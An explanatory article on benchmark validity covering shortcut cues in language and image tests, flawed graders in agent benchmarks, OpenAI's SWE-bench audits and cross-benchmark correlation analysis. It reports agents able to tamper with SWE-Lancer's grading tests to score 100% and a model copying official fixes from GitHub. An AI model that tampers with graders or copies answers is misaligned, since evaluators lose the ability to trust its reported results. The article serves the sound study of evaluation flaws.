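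Their test, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), contains 30,000 sentence pairs built from templates. The word-overlap rule and two narrower versions of it give the wrong answer for half of them. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI, and all of them did well on its ordinary test set. On HANS, they were almost always right where the rules worked, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% where the rules failed. Guessing would have given 50%. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, was the strongest of the four, but it scored 0% on pairs in which the hypothesis only swapped the subject and object.

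Difficulty doesn't explain this pattern, although the HANS items were harder than ordinary ones. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on them, and did about equally well where the rules worked (75%) and where they failed (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

McCoy and colleagues also retrained the models with 30,000 extra examples like those in HANS. BERT then did very well on HANS, while its score on the MultiNLI test set rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. A model that followed the shortcut and one that mostly didn't had therefore scored almost the same on the ordinary test. The retrained model may have learned the HANS templates rather than a general rule of inference. When they left some types of sentence out of the extra training, BERT handled some of those types well and failed on others.

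### An argument test with a word cue

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) studies a test that gives a system a claim, a reason for it and two possible assumptions. The system has to pick the assumption that makes the reason support the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

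BERT scored 77% in the best of 20 training runs, only three points below the average for people without training in the task. Niven and Kao found that the word "not" was a useful cue. It appeared in just one of the two assumptions in 64% of the items, and the assumption containing it was correct in 61% of those items. When they removed the claims and reasons and trained BERT on the assumptions alone, its best score was still 71%.

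They then added a copy of each item with the claim reversed. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the other assumption becomes the right one. Every word in the assumptions then appears equally often in right and wrong answers, so no word in them predicts the right answer. BERT's best score fell to 53% and its average to 50%, which is chance.

Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned "nothing about argument comprehension". That fairly describes these models, which had only 1,210 training items, but not language models in general. The original score was also not very repeatable when researchers retrained BERT, since 5 of the 20 runs failed to learn the task. But a trained model that always picks the same answers gets exactly the same score each time, whatever cue it uses.

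### Choosing an answer without the question

Multiple-choice benchmarks for today's language models have similar cues. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on items it had not seen in training.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Options only |
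|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images, with the images also removed) | 10% | 51% |

Some of these correct answers are lucky guesses. Suppose the model recognises the right option in a share k of the MMLU-Pro items and guesses among ten options in the rest. Then

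k + (1 − k)/10 = 0.41

so k is about 0.34, or roughly a third of the items.

Using language models to write wrong answers may make the problem worse. MMLU-Pro expands MMLU's four options to ten using GPT-4 Turbo, and the gap between the options-only score and guessing grew from 14 points to 31. The two benchmarks also contain different questions, so the added options may not explain the whole increase. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that inference items written by language models contain cues to the answer in a single sentence, as the crowdworkers' items did. Classifiers trained on one model's items worked better on other models' items than on human-written ones, which suggests that different models produce some of the same cues.

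Removing the cues is difficult. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a text, filtered to be harder for models to answer from the options alone. The models used for filtering had not been trained to do this, so the filter left in cues that a model could learn. After such training, Chandak and colleagues' model scored 93% on GoldenSwag from the options alone, compared with 87% on the unfiltered HellaSwag.

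*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) therefore proposes an audit before release. For an image benchmark, designers would remove the images, divide the items into several parts, and train a classifier on all but one part. They would test it on the remaining part, then repeat the process until they had tested every part. The result shows which items a system could answer by learning the benchmark's patterns, but not whether a particular model has learned them. Qwen3-4B, for example, scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone before its extra training.

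### Answering image questions without the image

In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five models the text of 23,250 items from 18 image benchmarks without the images. The models averaged 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. Some questions were worded so that only one answer was plausible, and others required only facts the models had already learned. The researchers removed 40.7% of the items because the models' average accuracy without the image was above 50%, or above 80% for yes-or-no questions.

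They then removed items that nearly every model solved and items with faulty answers or grading. The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3%, but their ranking hardly changed. Removing the easiest items lowers scores in any case, so the size of the fall is weak evidence of how much models had gained from shortcuts.

The most capable models also do well without images. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested such models on six image and video benchmarks. The models described images they had not received and reasoned from those descriptions. In every combination of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. This comparison can make vision look less important than it is. For example, a model that scores 45% without images and 85% with them fits this pattern, even though the images add 40 points and part of the 45% may come from guessing.

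Image benchmarks don't have to be this easy to answer from text. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports that six openly available models scored only 1% to 9% on its benchmark without the images. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) builds such checks into the design of a new Polish image benchmark, running the models once without the image and once without the question so readers can compare both results with the normal score.

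### Agents that earn credit without doing the task

In benchmarks for AI agents, the shortcut often lies in the grader. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set out two conditions for a sound result. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the capability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader gives credit if and only if the agent has completed the task. Together they link the capability to the score:

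capability ⇔ task completed ⇔ credit given

Zhu and colleagues turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which also covers how benchmark makers report results. It includes checks that the agent can't reach the answers, that traces of earlier tasks are gone, and that a reference solution passes. Zhu and colleagues also recommend looking for odd patterns in early trials. If agents fail only the easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on the hard ones, there may be a shortcut.

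They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. The table shows some of the errors they measured, including two in CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark they used to show how the checklist can improve a design.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | Up to 38 points too high |
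| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench | The grader accepts signs of an attack without checking that it ran | 32.5% too high |
| CVE-Bench | Agents can reach a target without carrying out the intended attack | 10% too high |
| WebArena | The grader accepts irrelevant additions and some empty answers | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
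| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites have changed since the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |

τ-bench tests customer service agents, and in some tasks the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged. An agent that never does anything also leaves it unchanged, so it passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Only 6% of the retail tasks have this flaw.

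On the impossible airline tasks, an agent that does nothing gets the same score as one that looks up the rule and refuses. The second agent deserves that credit, so not every score on the airline tasks is 38 points too high. But the credit can hide weak performance on the remaining tasks. Out of every 100 tasks, 38 are impossible, so an agent that passes all of those and scores 50% overall has completed only 12 of the other 62, or about 19%.

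Zhu and colleagues also found that agents in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, could tamper with the tests that graded them and score 100% without doing any of the work. This finding does not show that agents with published scores had done so. The KernelBench figure is stronger evidence of inflated results, because it comes from re-examining programs that another team had reported as correct. Faulty tests have also affected the SWE-bench family of coding benchmarks.

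### A fixed rule has no second rater

In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban explains why the usual checks on graders can miss these flaws. Agreement between raters is informative only if they can disagree. Many agent benchmarks use a single fixed rule, such as comparing a database with its expected state or running a set of software tests. The rule always gives the same verdict on the same outcome, and there is no second rater to disagree with it.

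Caban gives the example of a rule that credits any answer containing "Paris" when the question asks for the capital of France. The wrong answer "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" earns credit every time.

The remedy is to compare the rule's verdicts with careful human ones. Caban cites a study by Gurram that did this for a rule of the same kind. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.835 between two people, but only 0.049 between the rule and each of them.

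Caban also argues that errors build up over three stages: creating the tasks, simulating the user and grading the result. Each stage gets a validity between 0 and 1, and their product is meant to be an upper limit on the validity of the whole:

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

If the stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, the limit is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 0.42. Caban presents this as a conceptual model rather than a theorem, but says the limit holds even when the stages share biases.

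Multiplying the validity of each stage gives a reasonable estimate of overall validity when flaws are unrelated, but the product isn't an upper limit in general. Suppose validity means the share of tasks that a stage leaves sound, and three stages leave 70%, 75% and 80% sound. If flaws occur independently, 42% of tasks are sound throughout, which is the product. If the flaws overlap as much as possible, 70% are sound. If no task has more than one flaw, only 25% are. Errors in average scores can also cancel out, as when one flaw gives undeserved credit and another withholds deserved credit.

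Some of the numbers Caban puts into the model are also doubtful. For τ-bench's retail tasks, Caban uses a V₁ of 0.62, which comes from the 38% of *airline* tasks that a do-nothing agent passes. That agent passes 6% of retail tasks, which would give a V₁ of 0.94. With Caban's V₂ of 0.88 for speakers of Standard American English, this change raises the product of the first two stages from 0.55 to 0.83.

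Caban bases the V₁ of 0.59 for SWE-bench on a report that better tests changed 41% of the places on the leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, one version of the benchmark. But Zhu and colleagues, whom Caban cites for this, put the share of incorrect places at 24%. Changes in rank also don't show how many tasks are bad. Zhu and colleagues report that agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks without a correct solution, which would make V₁ about 0.95. Caban's 0.72 for OSWorld reflects an error that made scores too low and affected only the browser tasks.

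Caban doesn't calculate V_total for any benchmark. Three of the four benchmarks in the analysis use fixed rules for grading, so V₃, the agreement between raters, has no meaning for them. The fourth uses a language model for some of its grading, and nobody has published a comparison of that model with human graders. The multiplication is a useful reminder to check every stage, but nobody can yet use it to work out how much to discount a score.

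### Could the model have solved the item anyway?

A model that can pick the right option without seeing the question may also be able to answer the question when it sees it. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) develop this argument in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*. They gave 12 language models 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, once in full and once with only the options. Given only the options, every model beat chance, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

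The models' written reasoning showed how they might have done this. Sometimes they used a shallow cue, such as choosing 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number. More often they recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. On ARC, a model's guess at the question matched the real one 83% of the time when it then chose the right option, compared with 9% when it chose wrongly. A model that reconstructs the question still needs knowledge of the subject to answer it.

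Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and Balepur and colleagues couldn't rule out that the models had seen the questions in training. Still, their evidence shows why success without the question doesn't prove that an item is faulty. *BenchMarker* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding flawed multiple-choice questions, also supports this. Models did much better in the normal test on items that they could also answer from the options alone. But they did slightly worse than usual on the items that the toolkit flagged for shortcuts after considering how the models had succeeded. A count of items answered from the options alone therefore mixes flawed items with ones that are just easy.

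Comparing a model's scores on full and partial items helps, but it can't show for certain how the model answers when it has the whole item. *Mirage Probes* (2026) makes a similar point about images, that a model's output alone doesn't reveal whether it ignored a picture it was given. If adding the question or image doesn't raise the score, the shortcut is a likely explanation. If the score rises, the model is using the added information on some items, but it may still be using the shortcut on the rest.

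A better control keeps the whole item but makes the cue point to the wrong answer. Suppose a model follows the cue on a share s of the items and otherwise uses the capability, which gives the right answer with probability c. Then

accuracy when the cue is right = s + (1 − s)c

accuracy when the cue is wrong = (1 − s)c

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves s. If a model scores 90% when the cue is right and 60% when it is wrong, it follows the cue on 30% of the items. On the other 70%, its accuracy is 60/70, or about 86%, so it has much of the capability even though it also uses a shortcut.

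The older experiments gave very different results on this measure. On the HANS pairs that swapped subject and object, BERT followed the word-overlap rule every time. For the best model that Gururangan and colleagues tested on SNLI, the easy and hard scores give an s of about 21% and a c of about 92%. The SNLI estimates are rough, because the hard items may have been harder for reasons unrelated to the cues.

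The control only works if the altered items are as clear and as difficult as the originals. HANS tested people for this reason. When altered questions are ambiguous, the results can be disputed, as happened with GSM-Symbolic's irrelevant details. Testers can also make an equally large edit that leaves the cue in place. If both edits lower the score by the same amount, the cue probably isn't responsible for the drop.

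Balepur and colleagues edited the options of a question that asks which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The original options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only these options, a Google model chose the engine because it was the only object not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle. To find out whether the model also knew the chemistry, a tester would show it the question with the edited options.

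For agents, testers can fix the grader and regrade the same runs. If a run still earns credit, that is better evidence that the agent did the task. Runs that lose credit had relied on the flaw, but the agent might still be able to do the task without it, so the tester would have to run the agent again to find out.

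## Why did OpenAI abandon two leading coding benchmarks?

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting its models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark it had helped create, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. In July, it withdrew that recommendation. Both benchmarks grade AI agents with fixed, repeatable software tests, but OpenAI's audits found that many of these tests could reject correct programs and some could accept incomplete ones.

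### How SWE-bench turns a bug fix into a test

The original SWE-bench ("software engineering benchmark") came out in 2023 with 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem started as a bug report or request (an "issue") posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A developer later resolved the issue with a patch, a set of changes to the project's files, and supplied tests with it.

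According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), an agent gets the issue text and the code from before the fix, then writes a patch without seeing the tests. Some of the hidden tests fail on the old code and pass with the official fix, so they check whether the agent has solved the problem. The rest pass before and after the fix, so they check whether the agent has broken anything else. The agent earns credit only if its patch passes all the tests.

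The developers wrote their tests to check one particular fix, and other correct fixes can fail them. In one problem from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the reported bug is that the library ignores a setting called "copy". An agent that made the setting work would get no credit, because the hidden test requires a warning that the setting is out of date, in the exact words the developers chose in a discussion the agent can't see.

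### From 1,699 problems to 500

To remove problems like this one, OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators and 93 software developers, who screened 1,699 randomly chosen problems. Three developers rated each problem from 0 to 3 for how vague the description was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a problem if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3, or if anyone reported another major fault.

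This filtering removed 68.3% of the problems. The reviewers had flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, with many flagged for both. From the remaining 540 or so, OpenAI chose 500 for SWE-bench Verified. It included as many as it could of the problems that would take a developer more than an hour, and picked the rest at random.

OpenAI's best score with GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new set contained a larger share of quick fixes, which alone would raise scores. But scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible problems.

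### The February 2026 audit

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to faults in the problems. The company audited 138 problems that o3, one of its older models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

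They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow because they required details of the official fix that a correct solution didn't need. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they also checked for features missing from the description. A further 5.1% had other faults.

A problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has tests that are too narrow. The issue is a request for diagrams that show a program's type information. The official fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests try to import a function by that name. An agent that gives the same function another name fails before the tests check any of its work.

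One problem from sympy, a mathematics library, has tests that are too wide. The developers' patch fixed three separate issues with one function, and their tests cover all three, but the description given to the agent mentions only one. OpenAI found that models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI didn't calculate how far these faults would hold down a perfect programmer's score, but its figures allow a rough estimate:

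faulty problems = 0.594 × 138 ≈ 82

highest fair score = (500 − 82) / 500 ≈ 84%

A programmer who solved every sound problem, and never guessed a detail missing from the description, would score about 84%. A model could score higher, because OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. If all 31 were among the 82 faulty problems, a model that solved them and every sound problem would score 449 out of 500, or about 90%. Both estimates depend on the 362 problems outside the audit being sound.

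### Fixes recalled from memory

Some of those 31 solutions probably came from memory. In a problem from Django, a toolkit for building websites, the tests require a setting called `edit_only` that the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a setting with this name around version 4.1.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about every problem in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the official fix and 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. In the cases that looked most serious, another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

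All three models recalled some of the material. GPT-5.2 produced the official fix when given a fragment of one description. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that another fix had changed, and quoted a programmer's comment from the code verbatim. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem's description and fix, including line numbers, when given only the problem's ID.

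Memorization is especially useful on problems with narrow tests. A model that has seen the pylint fix can reproduce the function name the tests require, while an equally good programmer who hasn't seen it can only guess. As models solve more of the sound problems, faulty ones make up a growing share of those left, so further gains depend more on recall.

### The switch to SWE-Bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), at the data company Scale AI, had designed *SWE-Bench Pro* to avoid several of these weaknesses. It has 1,865 problems, 731 of them public, from 41 projects. The official fixes average 107 lines of code across four files. To discourage AI companies from training on the public problems, Deng and colleagues took them from projects whose licences restrict use of the code in closed commercial products. They also added a list of requirements to each description and, where relevant,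 the names of functions the tests would look for. The names should have prevented failures like the one in pylint.

OpenAI found fewer signs of memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. But the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, urged people not to adopt it. Its author had used Claude to help audit 100 randomly chosen problems and found that many of the tests barely checked the requested feature. One problem was to let users register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. In another, the project's developers had mistakenly reversed the meaning of "is not one of", and the tests required the same mistake.

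The best models' scores on the public problems still rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026. The rise is smaller if measured from the best score listed in Deng and colleagues' paper, 43.6%.

### The July 2026 audit

This time OpenAI started with an automated filter, which examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks. It flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and OpenAI reviewed those in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected each project's code, ran its tests and studied the failed attempts before a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before seeing the filter's analysis.

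The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The two reviews weren't fully independent, because both started from the same 286 tasks and the engineers could consult the filter's analysis. Neither group looked closely at the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both could have missed faults there.

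OpenAI sorted the faults into four main types.

| Fault | What happens | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | A correct solution fails because it differs from the official one in an unimportant detail | Lowers them |
| Underspecified prompt | The tests check for something that the agent had no reasonable way to infer | Lowers them |
| Misleading prompt | An agent that follows the instructions fails | Lowers them |
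| Low-coverage tests | An incomplete solution passes | Raises them |

In one task with a misleading prompt, the agent has to write a table of contents. The instructions specify the format character by character, with one space before a dividing line. The hidden tests require two spaces, so an agent that follows the instructions exactly gets no credit.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, the best score of 80.3% must include passes on some of them. OpenAI doesn't draw out this consequence, but the calculation is short. Even if the model solved every sound task, those would account for only 70 points:

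80.3 − 70 = 10.3 points from broken tasks

10.3 / 30 ≈ 34% of the broken tasks passed

The model therefore passed at least a third of the broken tasks, and more if it failed any sound ones. Low-coverage tests can explain only some of these passes. The engineers judged low coverage to be the main fault in about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), compared with 30 (4.1%) in the other review. Even if the model passed all of those tasks and every sound one, it would have needed about 36 more passes to reach its score on the engineers' figures, or 26 on the other review's. Those passes must have come from tasks whose main fault should make correct solutions fail.

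Some of those tasks may have been unfair but not impossible, so a model could have guessed the missing detail, remembered the official fix or found it online. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model with internet access copied official solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks. It isn't clear whether the model that scored 80.3% had similar internet access.

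### What an audit of failures misses

OpenAI chose the 138 Verified problems for its audit because a model kept failing them. This is a good way to find tests that reject correct solutions but a poor way to find tests that accept wrong ones, because a model would rarely keep failing a problem with very lenient tests. The 59.4% fault rate also applies only to the audited problems, and the audit gives no evidence that the other 362 have faults at the same rate.

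Other researchers have looked for wrong patches that pass the tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a system that writes plausible but wrong patches that the existing tests accept, then adds tests to catch them. It strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, and the scores of the top five agents fell by an average of 14.6 points. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an automated auditor wrote new tests to distinguish agents' patches from the official fix, and rejected 26.8% of the patches that had passed every test in Verified. That figure may be too high, because a new test counted if the agent's patch failed it and the official fix passed. A patch could therefore be rejected for differing from the official fix in a way the problem description allowed.

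*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a check for this problem. One AI agent looks for requirements that a passing patch may have missed and writes tests for them, keeping only tests that the official solution passes. A second agent then rejects any test of behaviour the task didn't require. Across five coding benchmarks, including Verified and Pro, the audit rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing attempts (34.4%), lowering the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. The audit didn't cover failed attempts, so it could only lower scores, just as an audit of failures mostly finds reasons to raise them.

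The two kinds of audit found errors of similar size in opposite directions. Faulty tests could lower a perfect solver's score on Verified by about 16 points, while lenient tests had added almost 15 points to the leading agents' scores. The average could therefore be roughly right even though many individual patches were graded wrongly. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) cites an automated audit in which removing flawed tasks raised the average Verified score by 9.9%, but the tasks that such an audit keeps can still have tests that accept incomplete patches. Even thorough tests don't cover everything that a project's maintainers want, and *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the passing patches.

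Correcting the tests also changes the leaderboard. When *SWE-ABS* applied its stronger tests, all of the top 30 agents moved and the leader fell to fifth. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) re-examined those results in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* and found that the correction reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had different scores. Removing the same share of each agent's passes at random reversed about as many. Neighbouring agents were typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, so their original order had been mostly noise. The stronger tests did help to identify a leading group, reducing the number of agents statistically tied for first place from 23 of the 30 to five.

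### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI published a repaired version of the public tasks in October 2026. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and dropped 89. Together these make up 66% of the benchmark, but that figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, for example to stop the grader from running a whole project's tests when only a few counted.

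The most common problem in the benchmark itself was an unstated requirement, which affected 141 tasks. The engineers repaired 119, mostly by adding a short statement of what the tests already checked. They dropped the other 22, including tasks whose tests depended on how the official fix was written, because explaining that would have given the solution away. For each revised description, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the official fix had to solve the task from the new text alone.

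One of these tasks asks for a list of the applications on a Mac. When an application's name is unreadable, the tests expect "Sample", but the original description led agents to answer "Sample.app". None of the four agent set-ups that Dan and colleagues tried solved the original version, but all five systems they checked solved it once the description mentioned removing ".app". Among the 27 tasks with repaired descriptions, no set-up had solved any of 18 before the repair, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18. This is strong evidence that missing information caused many of the failures, although a fuller description can also make a task easier.

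On the 642 tasks in the new version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested scored 87.2%. The agents had no internet access during the test, and a fresh copy of the software graded their patches so they couldn't tamper with the grader. But a model could still remember a fix it saw in training. Some incomplete solutions may also still pass, because the engineers added almost no new tests and dropped only 33 tasks for inadequate tests. OpenAI's engineers had chosen low coverage as the main fault in about twice as many tasks.

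### OpenAI as auditor and competitor

OpenAI sells coding models that are ranked on these leaderboards, so it has a commercial interest in which benchmarks people trust. In February it called for more privately written benchmarks and gave its own GDPval as an example. Private tasks are less likely to leak into training data, but they are harder for outsiders to check for faults.

On the other hand, the first audit exposed faults in a benchmark that OpenAI had helped build, and the second led it to retract its own advice. Others also found faults in both benchmarks. The LessWrong post warned about SWE-Bench Pro five months before OpenAI's retraction, and the audit cited in *Coding Agents Have Converged* found problems in more than a quarter of Verified's tasks. Scale AI had reason to defend its benchmark, but it dropped 89 of the public tasks.

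The evidence is weaker for OpenAI's broader conclusion that gains on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real-world programming. The company published examples of models recalling fixes, but no estimate of how many points recall had added to any model's score. Some of the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% could still have come from better programming.

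## Do benchmarks with the same label measure the same capability?

Audits like OpenAI's look for faults inside one benchmark, but researchers can also compare a benchmark with others. Two reasoning benchmarks should rank models in much the same order (convergent validity), and a history benchmark should rank them differently (discriminant validity). However, benchmarks can agree for reasons unrelated to the capabilities they are named after.

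### Separating the capability from the format

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, called every test a "trait-method unit" because its score depends partly on the trait and partly on the method used to measure it. To separate the two effects, researchers need to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and correlate every test with every other.

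Suppose testers measure many models' ability in mathematics and history, testing each subject with multiple-choice questions and with written answers graded by a language model. If the tests are valid, the correlations between them might look like these invented ones. Each figure in brackets is a test's reliability, which is its correlation with a repeat of itself.

| Valid tests | Maths, choice | History, choice | Maths, written | History, written |
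|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, choice | (0.80) | | | |
| History, choice | 0.31 | (0.80) | | |
| Maths, written | 0.70 | 0.21 | (0.80) | |
| History, written | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.31 | (0.80) |

The two mathematics tests agree at 0.70 despite their different formats. If the scores depended mostly on format, the table would look like this instead:

| Format-driven tests | Maths, choice | History, choice | Maths, written | History, written |
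|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, choice | (0.80) | | | |
| History, choice | 0.73 | (0.80) | | |
| Maths, written | 0.10 | 0.03 | (0.80) | |
| History, written | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.73 | (0.80) |

Both tables follow from the same assumptions. A share c of each test's variance comes from the capability, a share m from the format, and the rest from noise. The two capabilities correlate at 0.3 and the two formats have nothing in common, so the correlations are:

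same capability, different format = c

different capability, same format = 0.3c + m

different capability, different format = 0.3c

In the first table, c is 0.7 and m is 0.1, and in the second, c is 0.1 and m is 0.7. Reliability is c + m, so it is 0.80 in both, and rerunning the tests would not reveal the difference.

Campbell and Fiske set four conditions for valid tests. First, tests of the same trait by different methods should correlate substantially. Second, they should correlate more strongly than tests that share neither trait nor method. Third, they should correlate more strongly than tests of different traits by the same method. Fourth, the traits should relate to one another in the same pattern under every method, and checking this properly takes at least three traits. The second table fails the third condition badly, since 0.10 is far below 0.73.

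Real psychological tests often failed it too. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty, and a word-association test measured the same traits. The ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the two measures of courtesy correlated at only 0.13. Noise alone can't explain such a low figure, because measures with reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.28 could have correlated at up to √(0.82 × 0.28), or about 0.48.

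Campbell and Fiske saw reliability and validity as regions on a continuum. Reliability is agreement between two very similar ways of measuring a trait, and validity is agreement between two very different ways.

### Comparing 56 benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues adapted this method to existing benchmarks, which rarely test each capability in every format. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark by what it was supposed to measure. Seventeen had a capability label (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension or summarisation), and the other 39 had one of seven safety labels, such as bias or refusal of harmful requests.

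They excluded eight benchmarks whose rankings would have been uninformative. Four barely separated the best models from the average ones. The other four ranked models differently from an established evaluation project, mainly because of how models had to format their answers. The instructions for one of these, bAbI, specified a one-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 sampled questions needed two words, such as "west north". On those questions, 47 models scored zero.

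For the remaining 48 benchmarks, Desai and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between every pair. They also analysed individual answers on 37 benchmarks with items marked simply right or wrong, using item response theory. Their formula gives each language model m an ability θ_m and each item i a difficulty b_i:

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_m − b_i))

The researchers fitted the formula twice for each pair of benchmarks, first giving each model one ability for both benchmarks and then a separate ability for each. They held back a fifth of the answers and checked how well each version predicted them, using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. If using two abilities hardly improves the AUC, one ability describes both benchmarks about as well.

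| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from using two abilities |
|---|---|
| Same capability label | 0.012 |
| Same safety label | 0.032 |
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models differently. Their average rank correlation was 0.29 lower than that of capability benchmarks with the same label, and many correlations for bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content were close to zero or negative. A developer could therefore choose a bias benchmark on which its model happens to score well.

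These benchmarks have broad labels, partly because benchmark makers often describe their aims vaguely, and a concept such as bias may have several unrelated parts. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the benchmarks are badly made. They compare such a concept with the Apgar score for newborns, which combines five signs that needn't correlate.

Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, because those with different labels correlated as strongly as those with the same label, except in summarisation. A knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark differed no more in the abilities they required than two reasoning benchmarks did. The testing conditions may have contributed. Models had to answer multiple-choice questions in at most five tokens (words or pieces of words), which left no room to write out their reasoning and may have made some reasoning tests more like tests of recall.

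Over-refusal benchmarks, which check whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, were more successful. They are meant to catch a failing that refusal benchmarks miss, since a model that refuses everything passes a refusal test. With higher scores meaning better behaviour on both kinds of benchmark, the average correlation between them was −0.42. OR-Bench scores also agreed much more with scores on other over-refusal benchmarks than with scores on tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

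The large gain of 0.062 in the table doesn't prove that refusal and over-refusal are separate traits. The one-ability version of the formula can't represent benchmarks that rank models in opposite orders, so the gain could be large even if both kinds of benchmark reflected a single tendency to refuse. Even then, reporting both scores would show whether a model had become safer or just more cautious.

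### Does the answer format matter more than the label?

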